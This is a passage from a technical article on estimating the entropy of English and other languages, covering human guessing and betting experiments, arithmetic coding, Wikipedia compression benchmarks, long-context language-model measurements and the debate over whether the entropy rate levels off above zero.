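| 80% | 0.896 |
| 90% | 0.327 |

The Ukrainian team reported 1.201, choosing the 65% cut partly because its confidence interval was among the narrowest. A narrow interval shows that the remaining sessions resemble one another, but it isn't evidence that the cut is right. The estimate lies just above its own 95% interval of 1.10 to 1.19, a sign of the downward bias of small samples. The cut left about 120 predictions per position, far fewer than the 1,000 that Ren and colleagues recommend. The close match between the estimates for Ukrainian (1.20) and English (1.22) therefore depends a good deal on where each team set its cutoff.

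### People as measuring instruments

Betting is the better method in theory, but it is too laborious for subjects. Cover and King's subjects spent an average of five hours on 75 characters, or four minutes per character. At that rate, the 1,000 predictions that Ren and colleagues want for a single context length would take about 67 hours. Guessing is faster but less precise. Neither method suits Chinese or Japanese because, as Ren and colleagues point out, a subject might need thousands of guesses to find one character.

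Even a patient subject may be unable to express confidence as a number. Lavreniuk and colleagues argue that people are not conscious of the calculations behind their predictions, so the probabilities they report are likely to differ from the ones they use. People often give too much weight to unlikely outcomes, as buyers of lottery tickets do. If the most likely next character has a probability of 0.95 and the subject stakes only 0.80 of their capital on it, the error adds 0.14 bits to the estimate, even if they divide the rest in the right proportions. That is more than the difference between the estimates from Cover and King's best bettor and their committee.

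*Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) describes a simpler betting game, played online, in which 54 people saw two candidate tokens, one of them correct, and stated how likely each was. Each answer gives the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities. In principle, such ratios are enough to recover the correct token's probability, because dividing every token's probability by the correct token's and adding the results gives one over the correct token's probability. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, people can judge only a tiny sample of the pairs. The calculation also assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities after a given prompt, which seems doubtful because estimates in Cover and King's experiment ranged from 1.29 to 1.90 bits per character among people betting on the same sentence.

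Results vary just as much when both the texts and the people change. Ren and colleagues cite a 1998 experiment by Moradi and colleagues in which eight people guessed passages from four books, and the upper bounds ranged from 1.62 to 3.00 bits per character. Cover and King wrote that English comes from many sources, each with its own entropy.

With enough text and no selection of the results, experiments of this kind can establish an upper bound on the entropy of a body of text. Betting, like any measured loss, provides no lower bound. Cover and King described Shannon's lower bound as only a "lower bound to an upper bound", because it applies to the guesser's score rather than to the text. Current language models predict text better than people do. On the Ukrainian news sentences, Lavreniuk and colleagues measured 0.717 bits per character for Gemma-3 27B, an open model from Google, and 1.201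 for the selected volunteers, although the model also saw capitals and punctuation.

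## Upper bounds from text compression

Text compression has produced upper bounds on irreducible entropy from far larger samples of text than the human experiments used. Cover and King's 12 subjects spent about 60 hours in total betting on 75 characters, while a compression program can in effect bet on a billion. The size of the compressed file shows how well the program predicted the text. These bounds depend on whether the file size includes the model, and on how much of the text is markup or material the model has seen before.

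### Arithmetic coding

The ideal code length of a symbol with probability p is −log₂ p bits, which is rarely a whole number. For p = 0.6, it is 0.74 bits. Huffman coding gives each symbol its own string of binary digits, so it can't use less than one bit per symbol. Arithmetic coding avoids this limit by encoding the whole message as one number between 0 and 1.

Suppose a model always gives the symbols A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the message is ABA. The encoder divides the interval from 0 to 1 in proportion to these probabilities. A gets the part from 0 to 0.6, B the part from 0.6 to 0.9, and C the rest. The message starts with A, so the encoder keeps A's part and divides it in the same proportions for the next symbol.

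| Symbol | Probability | Interval afterwards | Width of interval | −log₂ of the probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 to 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.737 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.36 to 0.54 | 0.18 | 1.737 |
| A | 0.6 | 0.36 to 0.468 | 0.108 | 0.737 |

The final interval has a width of 0.108, the product of the three probabilities, so the summed loss is −log₂ 0.108 ≈ 3.21 bits. To identify a number in this interval, the encoder can write 0110, which makes the compressed message four bits long. This string is sufficient because every binary fraction that begins 0.0110 lies between 0.375 and 0.4375, inside the final interval.

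The decoder uses the same model to compute the same intervals. The number 0.375 lies in A's part of the first interval, then in B's part of that smaller interval, then in A's part of the next, which gives ABA. The file must also store the message's length or a stop symbol so that decoding ends in the right place.

The same reasoning works for a message of any length. If the model gives the message a probability of P, the encoder needs at most ⌈−log₂ P⌉ + 1 digits, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Binary strings of that length divide the interval from 0 to 1 into cells no more than half as wide as the final interval, so at least one cell fits inside it. The file is therefore less than two bits longer than the summed loss. Brown and colleagues use an equivalent formula. For ABA, the formula gives five bits, one more than the encoder needed.

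Huffman coding uses a whole number of bits for each symbol, while arithmetic coding rounds up to a whole bit only once per file. The best Huffman code for A, B and C averages 1.4 bits per symbol, compared with an entropy of 1.30. Over a billion symbols, the difference is about 13 megabytes.

With a language model, the probabilities change at every token, but the procedure is the same. In *tufazip*, Tommy He (2026) notes that for a fixed tokenizer, training a model to predict the next token and training it to compress text are the same task. The decoder must reproduce every probability exactly, because a slight difference could shift an interval and garble the rest of the text. The documentation for *cmix-obias* (2026), an entry in a compression contest, even includes a test of how the processor approximates reciprocals.

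### Brown and colleagues' word model of 1992

Brown and colleagues tested their model of word sequences on the Brown Corpus (named after Brown University), which contains 500 samples of American prose from 1961, or 5.96 million characters. A Huffman code based on character frequencies compressed the corpus to 4.46 bits per character, and the standard Unix compression program of the time reached 4.43. Their model, which they built from 583 million words of other text, reached 1.75.

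The model generates a word given the two words before it, then the word's spelling, its capitalization, and the spacing. Many three-word sequences never occur in the training text, so the model takes a weighted average of four estimates of each word's probability: its frequency after the previous two words, its frequency after the previous one, its overall frequency, and a uniform probability over the vocabulary. A separate portion of the training text determines the weights.

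Word choice accounted for 1.61 of the 1.75 bits, spelling for 0.08, capitalization for 0.04 and spacing for 0.02. The vocabulary of 293,181 entries covered 99% of the text. Spelling added bits only for words outside it, for which the model treated all 95 characters as equally likely. Brown and colleagues calculated that a sensible spelling model would save only 0.04 bits, so most of the possible improvement lay in predicting each word from more than the two before it. They also suggested that a model could learn from earlier parts of the test text while predicting later parts.

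### Teahan and Cleary's character models of 1996

Teahan and Cleary used prediction by partial matching (PPM), which already learned in this way. PPM counts which characters have followed each string of characters. After "thei", for example, it looks up what followed earlier occurrences of "thei" and combines this with the counts for shorter strings such as "hei" and "ei". Their version used at most the five preceding characters.

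PPM normally starts with empty tables and predicts badly until they fill up. Teahan and Cleary measured this effect on the last chapter of *Jefferson the Virginian*, reduced to 27 symbols. PPM needed 2.40 bits per character when it started with empty tables, and 1.60 after training on the rest of the book and its five sequels, 6.4 million characters in all. Replacing common letter pairs such as "th" with single symbols lowered this to 1.49.

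Related training text helped more than unrelated text. When Teahan and Cleary added 3.3 million characters of Jefferson's own writings, the result fell to 1.46, but adding the larger Brown Corpus instead lowered it only to 1.48. The difference between 1.46 and Brown and colleagues' 1.75 is weak evidence of which model was better, because the texts and alphabets differed. Teahan and Cleary found that converting text to 27 symbols improves compression by about 10% on its own.

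Teahan and Cleary thought that large improvements in machine models might be difficult to obtain, partly because programs had no access to the meaning of a text. They were also unhappy with PPM itself, because replacing letter pairs with single symbols changed its results, which should not have happened if the program had combined its counts properly.

### The Wikipedia contests

Since 2006, most of the competition has been to compress text from one source, a copy of English Wikipedia from March 2006. Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* ranks programs by the compressed size of enwik9, the first billion bytes of that copy, plus the size of the zipped decompressor. A smaller file, enwik8, contains the first 100 million bytes. In *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* (2006), Mahoney argued that modeling text well enough to compress it ideally would amount to passing the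 Turing test.

| Program | Total size for enwik9 (MB) | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| gzip | 322.63 | 2.58 |
| bzip2 | 254.01 | 2.03 |
| ppmd, a PPM program | 183.98 | 1.47 |
| cmix v21 | 108.24 | 0.87 |
| nncp v3.2 | 107.26 | 0.86 |
| tufazip | 105.39 | 0.84 |
| cmix-neif 2.0 | 89.35 | 0.71 |

The first two programs are everyday tools that mostly exploit repeated strings. Cmix is one of a family of hybrids that combine the predictions of many separate models, giving more weight to those that have recently done well. Bellard (2019) observed in *Lossless Data Compression with Neural Networks* that the best compressors had used neural networks mainly to mix the statistics of hand-coded models. His own program, nncp, makes all its predictions with a neural network, and it led the benchmark in March 2026.

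Tufazip, which also predicts with a neural network alone, took second place when He submitted it in September 2026. Two months later, Downing (2026) reported in *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB with self-learning AI transformer* that a dozen hybrid programs could beat it. The smallest total Downing lists is 89.35 MB, for cmix-neif 2.0. This comes from a press report, so it deserves a little more caution than the older figures.

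The Hutter Prize pays for improvements on the same file but limits programs to 10 gigabytes of memory and about 50 hours of running time. According to the prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, the record in April 2026 was 110,793,128 bytes, or 0.89 bits per byte, set by Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll in September 2024. Mahoney's benchmark lists the same program at 110,351,665 bytes. The prize's figure is 441,463 bytes larger because it includes the compressor, whose size is given in Orav and Knoll's *fx2-cmix*.

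The prize's limits exclude the benchmark's leading neural programs. For compression, nncp took 2.8 days and tufazip took about a week on two Nvidia B200 processors. Decompression takes about as long because the decoder has to make the same predictions.

### Whether the model's own size counts

A recipient needs the model as well as the compressed text, and there are three common ways to account for it.

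An adaptive compressor starts with an untrained model and updates it as it reads the text. The decompressor makes the same updates from the text it has already recovered, so the file doesn't have to include any weights (the numbers a neural network learns in training), but poor early predictions make the file longer. NNCP uses 1.19 bits per byte on enwik8, which is the first 100 million bytes of enwik9. Subtracting the compressed size of enwik8 from that of enwik9 leaves about 0.82 bits per byte for the other 900 million bytes, a drop of 32%.

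Some of that drop occurs because the later text is easier to compress. Gzip looks back only about 32,000 bytes, so it cannot build up statistics over the whole file, yet it also uses 13% fewer bits per byte on the later part. In *About the Test Data* (2011), Mahoney describes a highly compressible stretch of uniform articles and tables in the middle of enwik9. Learning probably accounts for much of the rest of nncp's improvement, although a strong compressor may also gain more than gzip from uniform articles.

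In a two-part code, the sender trains a model on the file, then sends the weights followed by the compressed text. The predictions are good from the start, but the weights take up space. Suppose a network with 100 million weights, stored at one byte each, compresses enwik9 to 0.70 bits per byte. The text takes 87.5 MB and the weights take 100 MB, so the total of 187.5 MB is far larger than nncp's. To do better than nncp, the sender would have to compress the weights to less than 20 MB, or about 1.6 bits per weight.

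The last approach counts only the size of the compressed text and leaves out the size of the pretrained model. In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Delétang and colleagues used Chinchilla, DeepMind's language model with 70 billion weights, to compress enwik9 to 8.3% of its original size, or 0.66 bits per byte. This is still lower than the 2026 total for cmix-neif. At two bytes per weight, however, the model takes up 140 gigabytes, 140 times the size of the original file.

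| Method, on a file of 1,000 MB | Compressed text (MB) | Model and program (MB) | Bits per byte, text only | Bits per byte, everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive (nncp) | 106.6 | 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Two-part code (invented example) | 87.5 | 100 | 0.70 | 1.50 |
| Pretrained model (Chinchilla) | 83 | 140,000 | 0.66 | 1,121 |

The ranking by text alone is the reverse of the ranking by total size. The ranking by total size depends on the length of the file, because the model's size stays the same however much text it compresses. Chinchilla uses about 0.19 fewer bits per byte than nncp, so it would have to compress about 6 trillion bytes of text, or 6,000 files the size of enwik9, to make up for its 140 gigabytes. As the amount of text grows, the contribution of any fixed model's size to the bits per byte approaches zero.

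Tufazip combines adaptive learning with a small two-part code. Its pretrained network has 34 million weights, compressed to 4.33 MB, or about one bit per weight. The decompressor copies that network's two trained layers into the twelve layers of a larger network with 163 million weights, which keeps learning as it processes the file. The archive doesn't have to contain the final weights, which would take 163 MB at one byte each, more than the entire archive. Including the starting weights reduces the total size only if they save more than 4.33 MB elsewhere, or 0.035 bits per byte. Hutter Prize entrants have to use even less space for pretrained weights, and cmix-obias includes only 23,002 bytes of them.

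Counting everything protects the result against tuning. If a code is chosen before anyone has seen the file, and the true source produces that file with probability P, the chance that the code stores it in at least k fewer bits than −log₂ P is at most 2⁻ᵏ. This follows from the Kraft inequality, which states that if the code uses L(x) bits for file x, the sum of 2^(−L(x)) over all possible files is at most 1. Each file that the code stores with a saving of at least k bits has a probability of at most 2⁻ᵏ × 2^(−L(x)), so the probabilities of all such files add up to at most 2⁻ᵏ.

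A decompressor and its data together form one message in a code whose messages are programs for an ordinary computer. So even if contestants study enwik9 for years and write programs specifically for it, the chance that the total size will be ten or more bytes below −log₂ P is less than one in 10²⁴. This bound does not hold if the decompressor can use a large model that isn't counted in the total, since the model could contain the file.

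A compression estimate can exclude the model's size if the developers finished the model before the test text existed, because the model's expected loss is then an upper bound on entropy whatever its size. Excluding the size is also appropriate when estimating the lowest loss a language model could reach, because developers don't add a model's size to its loss. The total size of an adaptive compressor's output is also a valid upper bound, but a looser one, because it includes the extra bits the compressor uses while learning English from a single file.

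### Test text in the training data, and markup

Wikipedia is a poor test for pretrained models because their developers nearly always train on it, as DeepMind did with Chinchilla. If a model compresses new text to 0.80 bits per byte but has memorized a tenth of the test file and compresses that part to 0.05, its overall score is 0.725. We can't tell from the score alone whether the improvement came from memorization or better prediction. Chinchilla's score of 0.66 is therefore an unreliable upper bound on the entropy of Wikipedia text. Web pages published after the model was trained largely avoid this problem, although they can still quote older pages.

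Later language model compressors also leave the model's size out of the compressed size. One reached 0.94 bits per byte on enwik8 in February 2026, compared with 1.17 for cmix. It needed 0.72 bits per byte on a document published after the model's training, which suggests that its good results don't come entirely from memorization, but this single document may have been easier to predict.

Markup lowers the average number of bits per byte even without memorization. Enwik9 is a database export, so it contains formatting codes, link syntax and templates as well as prose. If a quarter of a file's bytes are markup that compresses to 0.2 bits per byte, and the rest is prose that compresses to 1.0, the whole file averages 0.80 bits per byte, a fifth less than the prose alone.

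In his talk *The Hutter Prize*, Fraser (2026) pointed out that entries often exploit this structure, and that nobody knows whether the winners are learning syntax, meaning or just formatting. He suspected that recent entries are overfitted to enwik9. Orav and Knoll's program, for example, rearranges the articles into a more compressible order. This is fair because the contest's total includes whatever the decompressor needs to restore the original order. But a program tuned to enwik9 in this way would probably compress another part of Wikipedia less well, so its score is a bound for enwik9 and only a rough guide to other text.

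### Different results for different texts

The upper bound depends heavily on the type of text, even with the same program and alphabet. Teahan and Cleary ran PPM with empty tables and paired letters on four large texts, all reduced to 27 symbols.

| Text | Length (millions of characters) | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|
| King James Bible | 4.1 | 1.46 |
| Malone's *Jefferson and His Time* | 5.1 | 1.54 |
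| Jane Austen's complete works | 3.9 | 1.60 |
| Brown Corpus | 5.4 | 1.90 |

The Bible is full of stock phrases, and Malone and Austen each write in one style throughout. The Brown Corpus changes author and subject about every 2,000 words, so the statistics PPM has just gathered soon become less useful. These changes would affect a pretrained model less, because its training data would already include text on most of the subjects. The gap between the Brown Corpus and the other texts therefore reflects both how PPM learns and differences in the texts themselves.

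Errors in the text also affect the estimate. An electronic copy of *Far from the Madding Crowd* that researchers often used as a test file contained many typing mistakes, and Teahan and Cleary got 3% better compression with a corrected version.

Novels, encyclopedias and web pages also differ in what they leave unpredictable. A novel's plot is hard to predict, but its names and style stay the same for hundreds of pages. An encyclopedia has standard layouts but also dates and figures that are hard to guess, and web pages mix prose with menus, notices and product lists. The difference between 1.46 bits per character on a biography and 0.84 bits per byte on enwik9 therefore does not measure how much prediction improved between 1996 and 2026.

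### Why compression gives no lower bound

The size of a compressed file, like any measured loss, gives no lower bound on entropy, because a compressor can miss structure in the data. *Data Compression Explained* (Mahoney, 2013) uses the digits of π to compare codes for decimal digits, including a Huffman code that averages 3.4 bits per digit. A compressor that relies on digit frequencies can't do much better. Its results would level off at 3.32 bits, the entropy of ten equally likely digits, however many digits it processed. Yet a short program can calculate the digits of π, so a billion of them can be stored in almost no space.

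No general test can rule out such hidden regularities. Suppose an algorithm could find the length of the shortest program that outputs any given string. We could then write a program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first one that no program shorter than a million bits can output. But this program would itself be much shorter than a million bits, which is a contradiction.

For the same reason, a slowdown in the records doesn't show that they are close to the text's entropy. On enwik8, the Hutter Prize record fell from 1.47 bits per byte in 2006 to 1.22 in 2017. On enwik9, it fell by only 5% between 2019 and 2024, from 0.93 to 0.89. On Mahoney's benchmark, which doesn't impose the prize's limits on memory and time, the best total then fell by 17% in eight months, from 107.26 MB in March 2026 to 89.35 MB in November.

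## Whether entropy per character levels off in long texts

The entropy rate is defined for unlimited context, but every measurement so far used a limited amount, such as the 100 letters that Shannon's subject saw. Researchers disagree about whether entropy per character levels off above zero as the context grows. According to Scheibner and colleagues, Shannon took his results to suggest a plateau at around 100 letters. Hilberg, a German electrical engineer, argued in 1990 that the same results fit a curve that falls toward zero as one over the square root of the context length.

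Shannon's data cannot settle the question, because the trend beyond 14 letters depends entirely on his 100 predictions with 100 letters known.

### What a rate of zero would mean

Suppose that entropy falls as Hilberg proposed and that the next character has an entropy of 1 bit after 100 characters. After n characters, its entropy is then 10/√n bits, which is 0.1 bits after 10,000 characters and 0.01 bits after a million. An entropy of 0.01 bits per character amounts to one even choice between two options every 100 characters, or about one per sentence. The entropy never reaches zero in a finite text, so only a reader with an infinitely long past to draw on could predict the next character with certainty. This implication of Hilberg's law is "asymptotic determinism", which Dębowski calls a dubious condition.

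Even when the rate is zero, the total information in a text can keep growing, but more slowly than the text's length. *Entropy Rate Estimates for Natural Language* (Takahira, Tanaka-Ishii and Dębowski, 2016) gives the example of a source whose number of possible texts of n characters grows like 2^(A√n). In the case above, the first n characters contain about 20√n bits. A novel of a million characters would contain 20,000 bits, or 2,500 bytes, about as much as a page of uncompressed text. At 0.7 bits per character, roughly the best result on enwik9, the same novel would take 87,500 bytes. Compression results can't rule out the smaller figure, but it seems too small to account for a novelist's unpredictable choices.

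The entropy rate can be zero without such a steep fall. If entropy per character fell from 1 bit at 100 characters in proportion to n^(−0.1), it would also approach zero, but it would still be 0.40 bits at a million characters. For a language model with a fixed context length, the entropy floor can therefore be well above zero even if the entropy rate is zero.

### Fitting a curve to a short range

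To estimate the limit, researchers usually fit the formula that Ren and colleagues used for their guessing data:

h(n) = h + A n^(β−1)

Here h(n) is the entropy of the next character after n characters, h is the entropy rate, and β is between 0 and 1. Hilberg's proposal is the case where h = 0 and β = 1/2.

Curves with a positive h and curves with an h of zero can fit data from a short range of context lengths almost equally well. The two curves below use invented constants.

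| Characters of context | h = 0.8, A = 4, β = 0.5 | h = 0, A = 3.12, β = 0.7925 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 50 | 1.37 | 1.39 |
| 100 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| 10,000 | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.80 | 0.18 |

Between 25 and 100 characters, the curves never differ by more than about 0.02 bits, so telling them apart would take very precise data. At 10,000 characters, however, one is almost twice as high as the other. Hilberg's logarithmic axes do not solve the problem. On such axes, a curve that falls to zero as a power of n is a straight line, while a positive h makes the curve bend, but only slightly over a short range. The slope of the first curve changes only from −0.25 at 25 characters to −0.17 at 100. Scaling-law formulas whose limit is zero raise the same difficulty for model size.

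### Extrapolating from compressed text

Compression programs provide much longer curves. A researcher compresses the first n characters of a corpus, divides the compressed size by n, and repeats this for increasing n. Schürmann and Grassberger extrapolated these results with a variant of the formula, h + A n^(β−1) ln n. Takahira and colleagues report that the extrapolation gave about 1.7 bits per character for Shakespeare's collected works and 1.25 for the LOB corpus, a collection of modern British prose.

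Takahira and colleagues used a much larger sample, with 20 corpora in six languages and up to 7.8 gigabytes of text. They compressed it with the PPM program in 7-zip, a common compression tool. Changes of topic made the curves oscillate, so they shuffled the documents in each large corpus and averaged the results of ten random orders. Shuffling raised the estimated rate for the *Wall Street Journal* corpus by about 1%.

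They then compared three formulas. Schürmann and Grassberger's fitted worst, with an average error of 0.0194. A new formula, exp(h′ + A n^(β−1)), which levels off at e^(h′), fitted best.

| Formula | *Wall Street Journal* | English corpora | Chinese corpora | Average fitting error, all texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h + A n^(β−1) | 1.32 | 1.304 | 4.634 | 0.0113 |
| exp(h′ + A n^(β−1)) | 1.061 | 1.134 | 3.849 | 0.0084 |

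For the *Wall Street Journal*, the choice of formula changes the estimate by 0.26 bits per character, although Takahira and colleagues note that the two fits are hard to tell apart by eye. The new formula's smaller error is a reason to prefer it within the measured range, but is weak evidence about longer texts. Its β averaged 0.884 for the large corpora, so the gap between the logarithm of the estimate and that of its limit shrinks as n^(−0.116). Halving that gap takes almost 400 times as much text.

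β was similar in all six languages, which Takahira and colleagues interpret as a sign that all languages are equally hard to learn to predict. This points to a difference between their curves and Shannon's: PPM's results improve partly because it is still learning the language. The same happens even with a series of fair coin tosses, which has an entropy of exactly 1 bit per toss and no structure to find. In theory, PPM approaches that value in proportion to (log n)/n, and Lempel–Ziv programs, which look for repeated strings, only in proportion to 1/log n. Scheibner and colleagues argue that a model trained in advance is more relevant to what people usually mean by the entropy of English.

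Takahira and colleagues concluded that a zero entropy rate "cannot be completely excluded" but is highly unlikely. If the rate were zero, the logarithm of the compressed size per character would eventually fall without limit. Instead, the curves bent slightly upwards at the largest sizes, and the estimates hardly changed beyond about a billion characters.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because PPM predicts each character from at most the 32 before it. Takahira and colleagues themselves warn that a compressor with a limited window converges to the entropy for that window. When they shuffled the sentences of the *Wall Street Journal*, the results on large samples barely changed. PPM therefore gained almost nothing from sentence order, and its curve would level off even if a better predictor could keep improving with longer context.

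### Repeated passages and a weaker hypothesis

Dębowski, who was one of Takahira's co-authors, rejects Hilberg's original law but defends a weaker version. In the original, the total entropy of k characters is about Bk^β, with β near 1/2. The weaker version, which others proposed in the 1990s and 2000s, is

H(k) ≈ Bk^β + hk

and allows a positive entropy rate h. What remains of Hilberg's idea is the first term, which represents structure that a reader keeps discovering as the text goes on.

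This term implies that the information two neighboring stretches of k characters give about each other grows without limit as k increases. That information is the sum of their separate entropies minus their joint entropy, or 2H(k) − H(2k). The hk terms cancel, leaving (2 − 2^β)Bk^β. No model with a finite number of internal states can reproduce this growth. A model with 1,000 states, for instance, can carry at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, from the past to the future. Such long-range structure is compatible with an entropy rate of 1 bit per character as well as a rate of zero.

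Dębowski's evidence is the length of the longest passage that occurs at least twice in a text. In a text of n characters from a simple random source, this length grows in proportion to log n. In English, German and French texts, he found that it grows roughly as the cube of log n. Going from a thousand characters to a million doubles log n, so the longest repeat should become twice as long in the random text and about eight times as long in the natural-language texts.

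He then proved that such long repeats imply a zero rate for a different measure, conditional Rényi entropy. Shannon entropy is the average of −log P, while this measure is −log of the average P, so a few highly predictable passages can dominate it. Suppose the preceding text determines the next 100 characters in 1% of cases, perhaps because the writer is repeating a quotation, and leaves 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely options in the other 99%. The Shannon entropy of those 100 characters is 99 bits. The average probability is about 0.01, so the Rényi entropy is only 6.6 bits. If the passages were ten times as long and the percentages stayed the same, the Shannon entropy would be 990 bits, but the Rényi entropy would still be 6.6 bits.

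Long repeats are therefore compatible with a positive Shannon rate. It is an open question whether they support even the weaker hypothesis. Dębowski says the hypothesis would follow if all processes with a positive Shannon rate and a zero Rényi rate had unlimited information between past and future, but nobody has proved that they all do.

### Language models with 10,000 characters of context

Language models avoid two of the problems with PPM because they have learned English before the test begins and can use thousands of characters of context. Scheibner and colleagues measured the code length of the next token at each context length. They used three models released by other organizations (OLMo 2 1B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 8B) and trained a fourth, DCLM 1.7B, on less than a hundredth as much data as the others.

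For the main comparison, they used C4, a large filtered collection of web pages. Each curve is an average over 30,000 strings of 4,096 tokens, or 2,048 tokens for their own model. They left out shorter strings, so every point on a curve is an average over the same documents. The results describe long web pages, which may differ from typical ones.

With 100 characters of context, the code lengths lay within Shannon's bounds. They kept falling slowly up to the longest contexts, around 10,000 characters or more, with no sign of a plateau. Three of the four models agreed almost perfectly beyond 1,000 characters, although they differed considerably below 100. The fourth, DCLM 1.7B, did somewhat worse, and its curve fell a little more slowly. Scheibner and colleagues consider the results consistent with Hilberg's conjecture that entropy per character tends to zero, but the decline was much slower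 than data from short contexts would suggest.

Two changes contributed about equally to the decline. As the context grew, the models' predictions became almost certain for a growing share of tokens and slightly less uncertain for the rest. Memorization could also produce near-certainty, since a long context helps a model recognize a page from its training data. But Scheibner and colleagues found similar patterns in all nine collections, including BBC articles whose dates allow tests on text that cannot have been in the models' training data.

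The fall in code length may also be due to position in the document. The C4 strings all began within 100 characters of the start of a page, so characters predicted from longer contexts also came later in the page. If web pages tend to end in lists, notices or repeated phrases, the code length would fall for that reason alone. The Wikipedia results make this less likely to be the whole explanation. Scheibner and colleagues cut long articles into several strings, many of which started partway through an article, and the code length still kept falling well past 1,000 characters of context.

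Poetry was the exception, as OLMo 2's code lengths on a collection of poems from Project Gutenberg seemed to reach a plateau. These strings were about 8,000 characters long, so many probably spanned several poems, and one poem may not help much in predicting the next. The models' training data could also have contributed to the plateau.

They also looked for long-range structure without using a model. They counted how often each pair of characters occurs d characters apart, and calculated how much information one character gives about the other. About a billion samples let them detect values far below 0.0001 bits. Most of the information disappeared within 5 to 10 characters, but a small amount remained at distances of thousands of characters. On C4, this remainder fell roughly as d^(−0.12), so a tenfold increase in distance reduced it by only 24%. On Wikipedia, it was smaller and fell more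 abruptly beyond about 1,000 characters.

Such correlations do not show that distant characters depend on each other directly. If a page is written entirely in capitals, its first letter gives information about the case of its 5,000th, but a reader who has seen the few words before the 5,000th learns nothing more from the first. The falling code length is better evidence of direct dependence, because if each character depended only on the previous 1,000, the entropy would stop falling after 1,000 characters.

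Scheibner and colleagues describe two explanations for a continuing decline. Characters may depend directly on others thousands of characters away, or the whole text may share some hidden property, such as its subject or style, that a reader can estimate more and more precisely. In the second case, the code length must eventually level off at the entropy that remains once the property is known. Since they saw no plateau, they infer that this entropy is below half a bit per character.

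Estimated entropy per character could also level off too early because the model has not trained for long enough to learn to use distant text. In their training experiment, DCLM 1.7B quickly reached almost its final performance at short contexts but improved much more slowly at long ones.

### Theories that give a positive rate

Two theories from 2026 try to explain the entropy of text from its structure. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* assumes that readers divide a text into a few parts, those parts into smaller ones, and so on down to single tokens. The theory splits each chunk into at most K pieces by placing K − 1 dividers at random among its tokens, with every arrangement equally likely. The entropy of the resulting tree grows in proportion to the length of the text, at a rate that depends only on K.

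Zhong and colleagues, who developed the theory, had language models divide 925 stories from Reddit into such trees. The theory fitted the chunk sizes best with K = 4, which gives a rate of about 2.5 nats per token. Llama-3.3-70B had a loss of 2.56 on the same stories. At 3 to 4 characters per token, both figures are close to Shannon's 1 bit per character. The best K was 2 for children's stories written by AI, 3 for those written by people and 6 for modern poetry, and the measured losses rose in the same order.

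The match is interesting because K was chosen to fit the chunk sizes rather than the losses. But a tree shows where a text divides, not which words it contains, so it isn't clear why the two entropies should be equal. Most of the tree's entropy comes from the smallest chunks. For a story of 1,000 tokens, the first division into four parts accounts for only 19 of about 2,500 nats. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the rate can be sensitive to errors at small chunk sizes and that their theory leaves out word choice and syntax. The theory also can't help decide between Shannon and Hilberg, because a positive rate follows from the way the trees are built.

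De Giuli (2026), in *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model*, addresses the slow decline itself. The Random Language Model is a large family of grammars with randomly weighted rules. A rule replaces one hidden symbol with two others, as when a sentence becomes a subject and a predicate, or replaces a hidden symbol with a word. De Giuli assumes that each document has its own variant of a shared grammar, in which some rules are switched on and others off. A reader has to infer the variant from the text, and the first use of each rule reveals one bit about it. The entropy of the next token after K tokens is then

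L(K) = L∞ + p(K + 1) − p(K) bits

where p(K) is the average number of different rules used so far and L∞ is the entropy that remains once the grammar is known. If the next token has a 10% chance of bringing in a new rule, for example, the reader's ignorance of the grammar adds 0.1 bits. New rules become rarer as the text goes on. In the theory, p(K) grows roughly as K^a with a below 1, so the added entropy falls as K^(a−1). This is the usual extrapolation formula, with an explanation for its second term.

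De Giuli read the points off Scheibner and colleagues' published graphs and fitted the theory to them.

| Model and text | L∞ (nats per token) | L∞ (bits per character) | a − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, C4 | 2.35 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| OLMo 2, C4 | 2.40 | 0.72 | −0.64 |
| Qwen3, C4 | 2.48 | 0.76 | −0.75 |
| DCLM 1.7B, C4 | 2.70 | 0.84 | −0.79 |
| OLMo 2, Wikipedia | 2.20 | 0.69 | −0.91 |
| OLMo 2, Gutenberg poetry | 3.28 | 1.20 | −0.67 |

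The figures in bits are converted from nats using Scheibner and colleagues' average numbers of characters per token. De Giuli's own column has the same values, but three of the C4 models seem to be in the wrong order.

The fits are good over a wide range of context lengths, but they don't establish that the limit is positive. L∞ is a free constant that De Giuli fitted to the data, and he adjusted some of the fits by hand. Reducing the information per rule from 1 bit to 0.05 bits also gives equally good fits, because a change in the number of hidden symbols compensates for it.

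The most important discrepancy is at the longest contexts, where the measured code lengths for Llama and Qwen keep falling over the last fivefold increase in context, while De Giuli's curves are already flattening. His limits of 0.71 and 0.76 bits are also well above the half a bit that Scheibner and colleagues allow for an explanation of this kind. Under the theory, with the values fitted to OLMo 2 on C4, code length falls by only about 0.01 bits per character after the first 10,000 characters, which is less than the noise in the data.

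Longer contexts would directly test whether entropy per character levels off. Llama 3.2 1B accepts up to 128,000 tokens, or about 600,000 characters of web text, and Scheibner and colleagues say they are working on longer contexts. A code length clearly below 0.7 bits per character on comparable web pages would count against De Giuli's limits. A plateau would be harder to interpret, since a model's code length can level off before the entropy of the text does.

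## Kaplan's scaling laws of 2020, which had no floor term

Researchers can hold the context length fixed instead of increasing it, train larger and larger models, and extrapolate the losses. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues made this kind of extrapolation common with the formulas in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). These formulas have no constant for the irreducible loss of text, although many people believe they do, and the losses they predict fall towards zero.

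### Three power laws

Kaplan and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI company OpenAI, trained Transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models. The models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (weights), not counting those that encode the vocabulary and word positions. The training text was WebText2, a collection of 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and most models saw up to 1,024 tokens of context. The loss, in nats per token, followed a power law in each of three quantities, as long as the other two were not holding the model back:

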